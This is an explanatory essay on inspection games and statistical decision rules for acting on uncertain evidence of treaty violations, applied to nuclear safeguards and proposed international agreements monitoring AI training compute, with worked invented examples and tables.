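# Inspection Games and the Decision to Wait or Act on Evidence of a Treaty Violation

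## Waiting or acting on suspicion: the parts of the decision

States that sign an arms control agreement usually want to check that the other parties keep it, but the evidence they collect is rarely conclusive. An inspection game is a mathematical model of this situation. One side gathers evidence and decides whether to respond, the other decides whether to comply, and each must consider what the other is likely to do. Game theorists have built such models since the early 1960s, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. Statisticians had already been studying the narrower problem of how to choose between two explanations of noisy data and when to stop collecting more. Both lines of work are relevant to agreements about artificial intelligence (AI), where the evidence may be poor and the time to act on it short.

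Suppose two states have promised to declare every large training run, the often months-long computation that produces an AI model. Monitors read the power meters at a data centre in one state and find that it used more electricity this month than its declared work should need. The operator may be hiding a training run, but a heat wave, an inefficient program or a faulty meter would also explain the reading. If the monitors respond now, with sanctions or by restarting training that their own side had halted, they may punish a state that kept its word and wreck a working agreement. Waiting for next month's reading may give a cheating state another month of undeclared training.

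### Two errors and the weight of evidence

The inspector is the state or agency that gathers the evidence and decides whether to respond. The inspected state is the party whose compliance is in question. A false alarm is a response against a state that was complying, and α is its probability given compliance. A missed violation is a violation that draws no response before the damage is done, even if the inspector discovers it later, and β is its probability given a violation.

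An α of 5% means that the inspector wrongly accuses 5% of innocent states, not that 5% of accusations are wrong. If one inspected state in a hundred cheats and the inspector catches every cheat, an α of 5% produces about five false accusations for each correct one, because innocent states far outnumber cheats.

How much a meter reading should count depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if there is a violation than if there is none. If readings this high occur in 30% of months with a hidden training run and in 10% of months without one, the ratio is 3. If they occur equally often in both cases, the ratio is 1, and even an alarming reading gives the inspector no information about whether there is a violation.

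The likelihood ratio does not by itself give the probability of a violation. For that the inspector also needs a prior, the probability it gave to a violation before the evidence came in. The probability afterwards is the posterior, and Bayes' rule links the two in a simple way when one writes them as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An inspector who starts with a 10% prior probability of a violation has odds of 1 to 9. One monthly reading with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves the odds to 3 to 9, a posterior of 25%. A second such reading raises the posterior to 50% and a third to 75%, so three months of mildly suspicious readings make a violation probable even though none of them would justify much on its own.

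That multiplication is valid only if the readings are independent given whether the state is complying, which is a strong assumption in practice. A meter that reads 5% too high will do so every month, so three readings from it provide little more evidence than one.

The evidence threshold is the likelihood ratio or posterior probability at which the inspector responds. For a given body of evidence, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed violations, so where to set it depends on how harmful each error is. Waiting is useful because more evidence can reduce both kinds of error.

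The case against waiting is a matter of dates. Breakout time runs from the start of a violation until it yields an advantage that can no longer be undone. Since sanctions or countermeasures also need time to work, the inspector has less than that:

response window = breakout time − time a response needs to take effect

The detection delay is the time from the start of the violation until the inspector decides it has seen enough evidence. This delay has to fit inside this window.

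### How nuclear safeguards set a deadline

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and it has long planned its inspections around a deadline of this kind. It starts with a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn that material into the metal components of a weapon. The estimate uses assumptions that favour a cheating state: all the necessary plants exist, the state has tested its processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the device are ready.

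In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defined detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and held that this should roughly match the conversion time. The resulting timeliness goals govern how often inspectors check for a fast diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
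| Unirradiated plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg plutonium; 8 kg uranium-233; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds, mixtures or scrap | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment; thorium | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 t natural or 20 t depleted uranium); 20 t thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

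The 2022 edition keeps the same quantities and conversion times, but the IAEA treats detection time more loosely there, as a planning estimate, and describes targets that it sets separately for each state.

The last two columns are less reassuring than the method suggests, because every goal equals or exceeds the longest conversion time in its range. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have weapon components within ten days, weeks before the next inspection. Conversion time excludes transport to the plant and assembly of the device, which leaves some slack. But the goals also make no allowance for the time other states would need to respond. They are deadlines for detection, and a response window as defined above would be shorter.

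Under the 2001 rules, the IAEA may apply longer goals in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. This fits the agency's own reasoning, because a cheat without a hidden conversion plant would need longer to make a weapon. Ruling out such a plant can therefore give the agency more time, as faster detection can.

### What an AI agreement would monitor

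An AI agreement would need counterparts to these numbers. A limit on the computation used in one training run could correspond to the significant quantity, and the time from the start of a forbidden run to a usable model could correspond to the conversion time. Both values could change over time, whereas those for plutonium are fixed by physics. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, so a limit that was safe when the parties signed may not be safe two years later.

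Most proposals concentrate on "compute", meaning the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on uses that take thousands of these chips for several months, and split the inspector's work in two. For declared compute, the inspector checks that the models and outputs were produced as the state claims and that they have the properties the rules require. For undeclared compute, the inspector checks that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips large enough for a violation.

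The ambiguous power reading arises when an inspector looks for unexplained activity. One approach is to add up the chip-hours of all the work the inspector has verified, estimate from power meters or other sensors how many chip-hours the facility must have used, and check whether the difference is large enough for a forbidden training run. To use invented figures again, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspector can account for 95% of them, the rest equals 500 chips running continuously. That is probably harmless at one site, but across twenty such sites it adds up to 10,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that facilities with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run.

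They also think it will probably be difficult to tell training from other work by power consumption alone when the operator is a well-resourced state trying to disguise the training, although temporary access to the code would help. A power reading in a contested case will therefore often have a likelihood ratio near 1. They have little hope of finding covert data centres directly and would rather track chips from the factory.

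A state's refusal to cooperate can also be evidence, apart from any meter readings. Baker and colleagues point out that the other parties could presume a violation from such a refusal, as in nuclear non-proliferation. How strongly a refusal suggests a violation depends on how often honest states would refuse too, and they would have reasons to if their data centres also did military work.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation if they adopted such rules today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Satellites and intelligence agencies show a rival's investment in compute and power only in broad terms, and learning more detail requires the rival's cooperation.

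As of late November 2026, no agreement giving states the right to inspect one another's AI computing appears to be in force. The United States and China have agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other and expect to exchange methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They have also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A French-led declaration provides for information sharing and early warning, but it is non-binding, and the experts in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* doubt that it will achieve much. The accord that six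 American firms signed at the White House in September includes outside auditors, but it is domestic and voluntary, and it states no consequences for a firm that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

### A running example

There is no inspection record for an AI agreement, so any numbers must be assumed. The following invented example lets readers compare the recommendations that follow from different models for the same case.

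An inspector gets one reading a month from a data centre. The readings are scaled so that under compliance they follow a normal distribution with mean 0, the level the declared work should produce, and standard deviation 1, the ordinary month-to-month variation. A violation raises the mean to 0.5 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Breakout takes 14 months and a response takes 2, so the response window is 12 months, or 12 readings. The loss from a false alarm is 1, and a missed violation adds 9 to the loss from a violation answered in time.

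Several simplifications make the inspector's task easier than it would be in practice. The violation, if there is one, begins just before the first reading and continues at a steady level. The readings are independent, and the inspector knows both distributions. Any response within the window counts as equally good, whether it comes in month 2 or month 12.

For a single reading x, the likelihood ratio is e^(0.5x − 0.125). A complying state would exceed a reading of 2 in only about 2% of months, but the likelihood ratio at 2 is just 2.4, because readings that high are also rare under a violation. For twelve readings with sum S, the ratio is e^(0.5S − 1.5). It depends only on the sum, so the inspector can use the average without losing any relevant information.

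The average of twelve readings varies much less than a single one: its standard deviation is 1/√12, or about 0.29. It centres on 0 if the state complies and on 0.5 if it cheats. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations of the average, is

0.5 × √12 = 1.73

Suppose the inspector sets its cutoff halfway between the two centres, at an average of 0.25, where the likelihood ratio is 1. Each centre then lies 0.87 standard deviations from the cutoff, and a normal distribution has about 19% of its probability beyond that point. The chance of a false alarm if the state is complying and the chance of missing a violation if it is cheating are therefore both about 19%. No other rule for using the same twelve readings, including one that lets the inspector stop early, can bring both errors below that figure.

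| Monthly readings | Separation in standard deviations | Error rate when α = β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 31% |
| 8 | 1.41 | 24% |
| 12 (end of the window) | 1.73 | 19% |
| 24 | 2.45 | 11% |
| 44 | 3.32 | 5% |

The inspector can make the error rates unequal. If it holds α to 5%, β rises to about 47%, so it misses nearly half of all violations. If it insists on catching 90% of violations, α rises to about 33%. In nuclear accounting, the IAEA usually sets α at 0.05 or less and counts 90% as a high probability of detection. Meeting both standards here would take 35 monthly readings, almost three times what the window allows. The two cases are not quite comparable, because a false alarm in nuclear accounting leads to an investigation, while here it means a response against an innocent state.

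Separation grows only with the square root of the number of readings, so each extra month of waiting helps less than the one before. The first four months reduce the equal error rate from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 31%, while the last four before the deadline reduce it from 24% to 19%. Better sensors would reduce errors more. If the monthly noise were half as large, twelve readings would separate the two cases as well as 48 do now, and the equal error rate would fall to about 4%.

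## Setting a threshold from the costs of the two errors

Suppose the twelve months are over, the inspector has all the evidence it will get, and it must either respond or let the matter rest. Suppose also that the inspected state chose its conduct without regard to the inspector's rule. Real violators adapt, so *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a game in which the inspected state can manipulate the data. But the simpler problem has an exact solution, and the game models start from it.

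### The cost-ratio rule

Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, C_M the extra cost of missing a violation compared with answering it in time, and q the posterior probability of a violation.

An inspector that responds is wrong only if the state complied, so its expected loss from error is (1 − q) × C_FA. If it does nothing, the expected loss is q × C_M. Whatever damage a violation does even when the response is prompt occurs in both cases and cancels out. Responding is therefore cheaper when q × C_M is larger than (1 − q) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

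respond when q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

In the running example, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, so the threshold is a posterior of 10%. At that threshold, the inspector punishes a state that is nine times more likely to be innocent than guilty. The two risks balance there because a miss costs as much as nine false alarms.

The same rule can be written for the likelihood ratio. If p is the prior, Bayes' rule in odds form gives:

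respond when likelihood ratio > (C_FA / C_M) × (1 − p) / p

With a 5% prior probability of a violation, the odds of compliance are 19 to 1 and the cutoff is 19/9, or about 2.1. The prior affects the cutoff as much as the costs do. At a prior of 10%, the cutoff falls to 1, which is the halfway rule with a 19% rate for each type of error. At a prior of 1%, it rises to 11.

For twelve readings, a likelihood ratio of 2.1 corresponds to an average reading of about 0.37. A complying state's average exceeds that about 10% of the time, and a violating state's average falls below it about 33% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 50 of them violations, the inspector would respond to 33 violations, miss 17 and punish 92 innocent states. Almost three quarters of its responses would be mistakes, but the total loss would be 242, compared with 450 for an inspector that never responded and 950 for one that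 always did.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed a different approach in 1933. The inspector chooses the highest false-alarm rate it will tolerate, then looks for the rule that misses the fewest violations within that limit. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this rule is to respond when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff, which is set so that the false-alarm rate α equals the limit.

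The reason is that α limits the total probability of a false alarm. Each possible set of readings that triggers a response adds its probability under compliance to that total, and adds its probability under violation to the chance of catching a cheat. The likelihood ratio therefore measures the detection probability gained per unit of false-alarm probability. The inspector should include the readings with the highest ratio first and stop when the false-alarm probability reaches α.

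Both approaches give a likelihood-ratio cutoff and differ only in how the inspector chooses it. The Neyman–Pearson approach requires neither a prior nor a cost ratio. The version in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019), for example, assumes no knowledge of how likely the other party is to be an attacker.

Fixing α before the test is convenient for an international agency because applying the cost rule openly would require it to defend, before its own members, a probability that one of them is cheating and a value for the harm of wrongly accusing that member. The IAEA gives a more practical reason for fixing α in advance and keeping it small, which is to limit the number of false anomalies that inspectors must investigate. Its 2022 glossary gives 1% as an example, while the 2001 edition says α is usually 5% or less. For material balances, the agency commonly treats a discrepancy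 as significant when it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. If measurement errors are normally distributed, discrepancies that large occur by chance about 4.6% of the time for the two-standard-deviation threshold and 0.3% for the three.

The agency plans its sampling around detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%. If N is the number of items in store and D the number a cheat would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity, the glossary's formula for the number of items to check is:

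n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

If a cheat would need to falsify 10 of 100 containers, inspectors must check 3 containers for a 20% chance of detection, 7 for 50% and 21 for 90%. The formula assumes that checking a falsified container always exposes it, so the real probabilities can be lower.

*Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors*, a 2021 proposal to monitor naval reactors through the particles they emit, holds false positives below 5% even though it treats a false negative as much more costly. It also finds that the host country could exploit this limit by choosing the distance between reactor and detector. For domestic plants, the US federal regulations in the eCFR instead calculate the alarm threshold from a required probability of detecting a given loss, so the false-alarm rate depends on the noise.

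Fixing one error rate still requires a judgement about costs. The IAEA acknowledged in the early 1980s that its detection goals, including the false-alarm probability, could not be deduced from physical or technical axioms and involved policy. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), an advisory group had proposed the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines rather than requirements.

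Each rule in the running example implies a judgement about the costs of the two errors. The fifth column below gives that judgement as the cost ratio C_M / C_FA at which the rule would be best, given a 5% prior. The last column gives the loss in 1,000 cases if the true costs are 1 and 9.

| Rule | α | β | Likelihood-ratio cutoff | Implied cost ratio | Loss per 1,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
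| α fixed at 1% | 1% | 72% | 12.5 | 1.5 | 335 |
| α fixed at 5% | 5% | 47% | 3.9 | 4.9 | 257 |
| Cost-ratio rule | 10% | 33% | 2.1 | 9 | 242 |
| Detection fixed at 90% | 33% | 10% | 0.49 | 39 | 355 |

An inspector that uses the conventional 5% threshold does only slightly worse than one that knows the costs and the prior. An inspector that uses 1% does worse, because it behaves as if a miss were barely worse than a false alarm. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) gives a similar result for a problem about the shape of a spectral line, where requiring decisive evidence leaves less than a 40% chance of recognising the alternative when it is true.

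The IAEA's 1% may still suit its own tests. With costs of 1 and 9, 1% is the best choice when the prior is about 0.9%, and an agency that runs many routine tests on mostly honest states may well have a prior that low for each test. But the IAEA's use of 1% is a poor reason to use it in an AI agreement, where the prior may be higher and the response more drastic than an investigation.

### What belongs in each cost

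The cost of each error should include only what the decision changes. For a false alarm, that is how much worse it is to respond to an innocent state than to leave it alone.

A false accusation first harms the accused state. In the same early account, the IAEA expected that a state it formally found in violation would suffer at least some public humiliation. The agency could also suspend assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment, and report the state to the UN Security Council. It expected the individual reactions of other governments to matter more than any of these, and to vary with the state's geopolitical position and its dependence on foreign supplies. It also observed that governments are very reluctant to say in advance what sanctions they would impose. An inspector estimating C_FA therefore has to guess how other governments will react.

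An inspector that weighs the interests of all the parties would count these harms directly. One that cares only about its own side would count them only to the extent that they lead to harm to that side, through retaliation or because the accused state leaves the agreement. If the agreement collapses, the loss is all the harm it would have prevented in its remaining years. Under an AI agreement, this could be the largest loss from a false alarm. If the inspector's side responds by restarting training it had halted, the innocent state has an obvious reason to restart too, and the false alarm produces the race that the parties had agreed to avoid.

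Lost credibility is harder to estimate because it grows with repeated false alarms. Other governments may forgive one mistaken accusation, but after several they may decline to join sanctions even when the evidence is good. C_FA then rises with the false-alarm rate, whereas the rule assumes it is constant.

C_M is mostly the value of the lead that the violator gains and the inspector can no longer undo. The size of that lead depends on who is cheating. The IAEA noted that one significant quantity of plutonium could have considerable political consequences in the hands of some states without nuclear weapons, but hardly any in a state that already had them. Likewise, a hidden training run might give a state near the frontier a decisive advantage, but only help a state two years behind catch up part of the way.

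C_M also depends on whether the response works. Suppose the 9 in the example is the damage a fully effective response would prevent, but sanctions stop the violation only half the time. Responding then saves 4.5 on average, and the posterior threshold rises from 10% to 18%. If the response also harms the inspector's side, that harm is subtracted from the 4.5 and raises the threshold further. The IAEA thought collective sanctions had not been very effective, citing those against Italy in the 1930s and Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s. An inspector with only weak sanctions should therefore demand more evidence before using them, even if the violation is alarming.

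### When the costs are uncertain by a factor of ten

Most of these items cannot be measured, so an estimate of the cost ratio could easily be ten times too high or too low. The next table keeps the 5% prior and the twelve readings and changes only the ratio.

| C_M / C_FA | Posterior threshold | Likelihood-ratio cutoff | α | β | Share of responses that hit an innocent state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
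| 0.9 | 53% | 21 | 0.4% | 81% | 31% |
| 9 | 10% | 2.1 | 10% | 33% | 73% |
| 90 | 1.1% | 0.21 | 51% | 4% | 91% |
| 900 | 0.11% | 0.021 | 91% | 0.1% | 95% |

A tenfold change in how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm changes the likelihood-ratio cutoff tenfold, and a single monthly reading will almost never shift the odds that much. Two inspectors who agree on the prior and on every reading could reach opposite decisions because one thinks a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 90 times as bad.

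An inspector that cannot settle the ratio of the two costs can still apply the rule, because expected loss depends only on the average of each cost, but the result depends on which cost is uncertain. Suppose C_FA is known to be 1, while C_M is equally likely to be 0.9, 9 or 90. The average C_M is 33, and the posterior threshold falls to about 3%. If instead C_M is known to be 9 and C_FA is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10, the average C_FA is 3.7 and the threshold rises to 29%. The middle estimate of the ratio is 1 to 9 in both cases. The worst outcome the inspector considers plausible dominates the average, so an inspector that considers extreme costs for only one error will get a threshold skewed toward avoiding that error.

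### If a miss would be catastrophic

If a secretly trained system could give one state permanent dominance or kill everyone, C_M might be thousands of times C_FA. The rule would then seem to justify a response on almost no evidence. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) finds the same tendency in a model of specialised systems that must hand over tasks they might fatally mishandle. In that model, the best detector with fixed capabilities moves "toward paranoia" as the stakes rise.

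The arithmetic is correct. Once the ratio passes 19, an inspector with a 5% prior should respond unless the evidence points towards compliance. At a ratio of 90, the inspector punishes about half of all complying states. At 900, the inspector punishes about nine in ten, and monitoring has almost no effect on the decision. An agreement is unlikely to survive many rounds of this, so C_FA must be larger than the modest figure that made the ratio so high.

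The objection holds only if C_M alone includes the risk of catastrophe. A false alarm also raises that risk if it can destroy the agreement and restart an unrestrained race. Say that a miss raises the probability of catastrophe by 9 percentage points and a false alarm raises it by 1 point. As the catastrophe gets worse, the ratio of the two costs approaches 9, so the posterior threshold stays near 10%. The inspector then needs to estimate how much each error raises the risk, which is difficult, but does not need to put a value on the catastrophe.

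A false alarm may sometimes add nothing to the danger, for example when the response is mild and easy to reverse, and a very low threshold is then right. When the stakes are high and the response is drastic, getting better evidence is more promising than lowering the threshold. In Qian's model, the cost of detection grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. Similarly, to cut misses in the running example from 33% to 0.33% while keeping false alarms at 10%, the inspector would need about 64 readings instead of 12. The inspector doesn't have time for 64 monthly readings, but sensors with a little less than half the present noise would give the same error rates within the year.

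## The inspection game with fallible evidence

The cost-ratio rule takes the probability of a violation as given. In the running example, an inspector with a 5% prior catches 67% of violations. A state that expects this may decide that cheating is not worth the risk, in which case the 5% was too high. The inspector should then demand more evidence, but if it demands much more, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies at which this adjustment stops because neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

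### Why neither side can settle on one action

In the simplest inspection game, a state chooses whether to comply or violate, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. An inspection is costly but always reveals whether the state has complied.

In this example, the state gets 0 for complying, +1 for an undetected violation and −2 for a detected one. An inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.9, and an undetected violation lowers it by 9. The table lists the inspector's payoff first and the state's second, and leaves out any harm from detected violations.

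| | State complies | State violates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector inspects | −0.9, 0 | −0.9, −2 |
| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 0 | −9, +1 |

In every cell, one side would rather have chosen differently. If the state complies, the inspector saves money by not inspecting. If the inspector doesn't inspect, the state does better by violating. If the state violates, the inspector wants to inspect, and if the inspector inspects, the state wants to comply. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies, where each side always does the same thing.

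The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each side chooses its action with some probability. Suppose the inspector inspects with probability p. The state then gets −2p + (1 − p), or 1 − 3p, on average from violating and 0 from complying. These are equal when p is one third, the only value at which the state is willing to mix. It would always comply at a higher p and always violate at a lower one. Likewise, if the state violates with probability q, the inspector loses 9q on average by staying at home and 0.9 by inspecting, so it is willing to mix only when q is 10%.

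Harsher punishment reduces inspections but not violations, because each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty for a caught violation doubles to −4, the inspector needs to inspect only a fifth of the time, while the violation rate remains 10% because the inspector's payoffs haven't changed.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the same reasoning to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share riding without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, the company would check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% would ride without a ticket. The fines should then exactly cover the cost of the checks, however many the company makes.

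Munich checked passengers at roughly the predicted rate, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors before they can check tickets, and that passengers differ too much in when and how often they travel for one average rate to fit everyone.

### Adding false alarms and missed violations

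Game theorists who studied inspections under a nuclear test ban in the 1960s paid little attention to measurement error. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), that changed with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because the treaty relied on accounting for nuclear material, which no plant can weigh exactly.

In the running example the readings arrive every month anyway, so checking them costs nothing extra. If they never produced false alarms, the inspector could respond to every suspicious reading, and the state would comply as long as a violation had at least a one-in-three chance of discovery. With false alarms, full compliance cannot be an equilibrium. If every state complied, every response would be a mistake, so the inspector would do best never to respond, and states would then gain by violating. Universal violation cannot be an equilibrium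 either, because the inspector would respond to every state regardless of the evidence, and a state certain to face a response would rather comply. False alarms therefore play the same role here as the cost of inspections in the simpler game.

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, solve a game of this kind for a nuclear plant whose operator may divert material. The operator decides at the start whether to divert, and the inspector decides at the end whether to raise an alarm. The inspector can choose any false-alarm rate α, but the quality of its measurements then determines the lowest miss rate it can achieve, which they write as β(α). For the twelve readings in the running example,

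β(α) = Φ(z − 1.73)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations that a complying state exceeds with probability α. The curve starts at β = 1 for an inspector that never responds and falls to 0 for one that always does. The rules compared in the last section are points on it.

A violator can also choose how to cheat, for example by taking a little each month or everything at once. Avenhaus and Zamir model this choice as an auxiliary game, which begins after the state has decided to violate and the inspector has fixed α. The game is zero-sum, and its payoff is the probability of detection, which the state wants to minimize and the inspector wants to maximize. The state chooses how to distribute a fixed total over the periods, and the inspector chooses among all tests with a false-alarm rate of at most α. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best such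 test against any given plan.

For normally distributed readings, the inspector's best test again uses only their sum. If the readings are independent and equally noisy, the violator's best plan is to spread the violation evenly across periods. In the running example, the total is 12 × 0.5 = 6. A state that moved all of it into one month would gain nothing against a test on the sum, and an inspector who expected such a spike could look for it and detect it more easily. A strategic violator would therefore choose the steady violation that the example assumed, provided that only the total matters to it, not the timing.

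None of this depends on how much either side values the outcomes. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) likewise separate technical parameters from political ones. Technical parameters, such as detection probabilities, are enough to find the best way of hiding or finding a violation that is already under way, but analysts need the political parameters to study deterrence.

### Solving the running example

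The state's payoffs remain 0 for compliance, +1 for a violation that escapes detection and −2 for one that draws a response. A false accusation now costs an innocent state 0.5. On average the state gets:

complying: −0.5α

violating: −2(1 − β) + β = 3β − 2

These are equal when

β = 2/3 − α/6

The state complies if the inspector misses fewer violations than this, and violates if the inspector misses more. An inspector using the conventional 5% threshold misses 47%, so a violation would bring the state −0.6 on average and it would comply. With a 1% threshold, the inspector misses 72% and a violation brings +0.17 on average, so every state with these payoffs would violate.

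The state is indifferent between complying and violating only where the inspector's curve β(α) meets this line. At that point, the false-alarm rate is about 1.6% and the miss rate is about 66%. The cutoff is an average reading of 0.62, where the likelihood ratio is about 9.3.

The inspector's costs have not yet entered the calculation. They matter because the inspector must also be content with this cutoff, and by the cost-ratio rule it will be content only if

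9.3 = (1/9) × (1 − q)/q

The odds of compliance must therefore be 84 to 1, so the violation rate q is about 1.2%. In general, if a caught violation costs the state b and a false accusation h, both measured in units of its gain from an undetected violation, and if λ is the likelihood ratio at the cutoff, then

β(α) = (b − hα)/(1 + b) determines α, and with it λ

q = C_FA / (C_FA + λ × C_M)

Avenhaus and Zamir prove that this equilibrium is unique if a caught violator suffers more than a falsely accused state and the inspector considers a missed violation worse than any response.

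To see why the adjustment stops there, suppose that only 1% of states violated. The cost-ratio rule would put the cutoff at 11, and the inspector would detect about 30% of violations. Cheating would then bring an average profit of 0.09, so more states would cheat. At a violation rate of 5%, the inspector would detect 67% of violations and cheating would bring an average loss of 1.0, so fewer states would cheat. The inspector uses a fixed cutoff and does not have to randomise, because the noise in the readings already leaves the state uncertain about whether it will get caught.

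Among 1,000 states in this equilibrium, about 12 violate the treaty. The inspector punishes 4 of them and misses 8. It also punishes 15 innocent states, so about four fifths of its punishments are mistakes.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | α | Detection | Likelihood-ratio cutoff | Violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running example | 1.6% | 34% | 9.3 | 1.2% |
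| False alarm costs the inspector twice as much | 1.6% | 34% | 9.3 | 2.3% |
| Miss costs the inspector ten times as much | 1.6% | 34% | 9.3 | 0.12% |
| Penalty for a caught violation doubles to −4 | 0.5% | 20% | 19 | 0.6% |
| Gain from an undetected violation doubles to +2 | 4.3% | 51% | 4.4 | 2.5% |
| Sensor noise halves | 0.005% | 33% | 1,800 | 0.006% |
| Sensors give no information | 40% | 40% | 1 | 10% |

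The second row is probably the most surprising because the evidence threshold doesn't change. An inspector that considers false alarms twice as bad would at first demand twice as much evidence. But it would then detect only about 20% of violations, and a state would gain almost 0.4 on average from a violation. States would therefore cheat more often, until the inspector had enough reason to return to the old threshold.

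A tenfold change in the cost ratio changed the cutoff tenfold when the prior was fixed, but here it has no effect on the cutoff because the violation rate adjusts to offset it completely. In principle, an inspector can therefore find its cutoff without knowing how bad a miss would be, which is hard to estimate. But it now has to know what the other government would gain from cheating and how much that government fears a response, which may be no easier to estimate. The harm to a falsely accused state matters little in the example because false accusations are so rare. Setting that harm to zero raises the cutoff only from 9.3 to about 9.5.

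Harsher penalties reduce violations here, unlike in the two-by-two game. With a penalty of −4, the inspector can deter the state with a lower chance of detection, so the inspector responds only to stronger evidence. Evidence at that higher cutoff justifies a response even if the state violates less often.

Much of this depends on the inspector being free to move its cutoff. Avenhaus also solves a version in which the test has a fixed false-alarm rate and the inspector decides only whether to use it. With the rate fixed at 5% in the running example, the inspector would use the test at random about 63% of the time. It would still detect 34% of violations, roughly the share needed for deterrence, but it would accuse 3.2% of innocent states, compared with 1.6% when it can move the cutoff.

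The calculation assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs and reason correctly about them. It also derives the prior instead of taking it as an input, which not everyone accepts, as the next section discusses. Finally, it assumes that the inspector does not commit to a cutoff in advance. An inspector that could announce a rule and be sure to keep it would do better, as a later section explains.

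### Punishment in laboratory inspection games

The two-by-two game predicts that raising the penalty should reduce inspections but not violations. This could explain why many field studies had failed to find that harsher punishment lowers crime. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the prediction in a laboratory experiment and found support for it. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, instead conclude from two laboratory experiments that punishment does deter crime, because people reason only a limited number of steps ahead.

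This explanation is plausible. A would-be offender who hears of a higher penalty sees at once that offending has become less attractive. To reach the equilibrium, the offender must also realise that inspectors will expect fewer offences and so inspect less, which makes offending as attractive as before. Someone who stops after the first step will offend less often.

The finding fits the game with fallible evidence better than the simpler game, because with fallible evidence a harsher penalty lowers the violation rate even if both sides reason perfectly. The prediction about the inspector's losses from false alarms is more open to doubt. It requires the inspected state to work out how reluctant the inspector is to accuse anyone and to cheat more because of it, and people in the laboratory seem to cut this kind of reasoning short. Governments have analysts and years to study each other, so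 they may reason further than a participant in an experiment. But they can also misjudge each other badly, and we can learn little about how often they do from an experiment with small stakes.

### Why better monitoring can leave more doubt

In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials wanted verification systems that would leave little ambiguity about whether the Soviet Union was complying. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, thought this was the wrong standard. He measures ambiguity by how close the inspector's posterior probability of a violation is to 50%, and shows that a better system can move it closer.

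His game is similar to the one above, except that the inspector does not know how much the state would gain from undetected cheating and regards every gain between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A caught violation gives the state −1, and compliance gives it 0 whether or not the inspector accuses it. No state has to randomise in this version, because those with a large enough gain cheat and the others comply. The inspector values a treaty that both sides keep at 1, any accusation at 0 and a missed violation at −1, so it should accuse when the posterior probability of a violation is above 50%. Its evidence is a single indicator that reads "guilty" or "innocent".

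O'Neill compares two such indicators. The two accusation rates in the table follow from his equilibrium strategies.

| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads "guilty" if the state violates | 30% | 76% |
| Reads "guilty" if the state complies | 20% | 10% |
| Inspector accuses a violator | 32% | 47% |
| Inspector accuses a complying state | 22% | 6% |
| Violation rate | 53% | 12% |
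| Posterior after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Posterior after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

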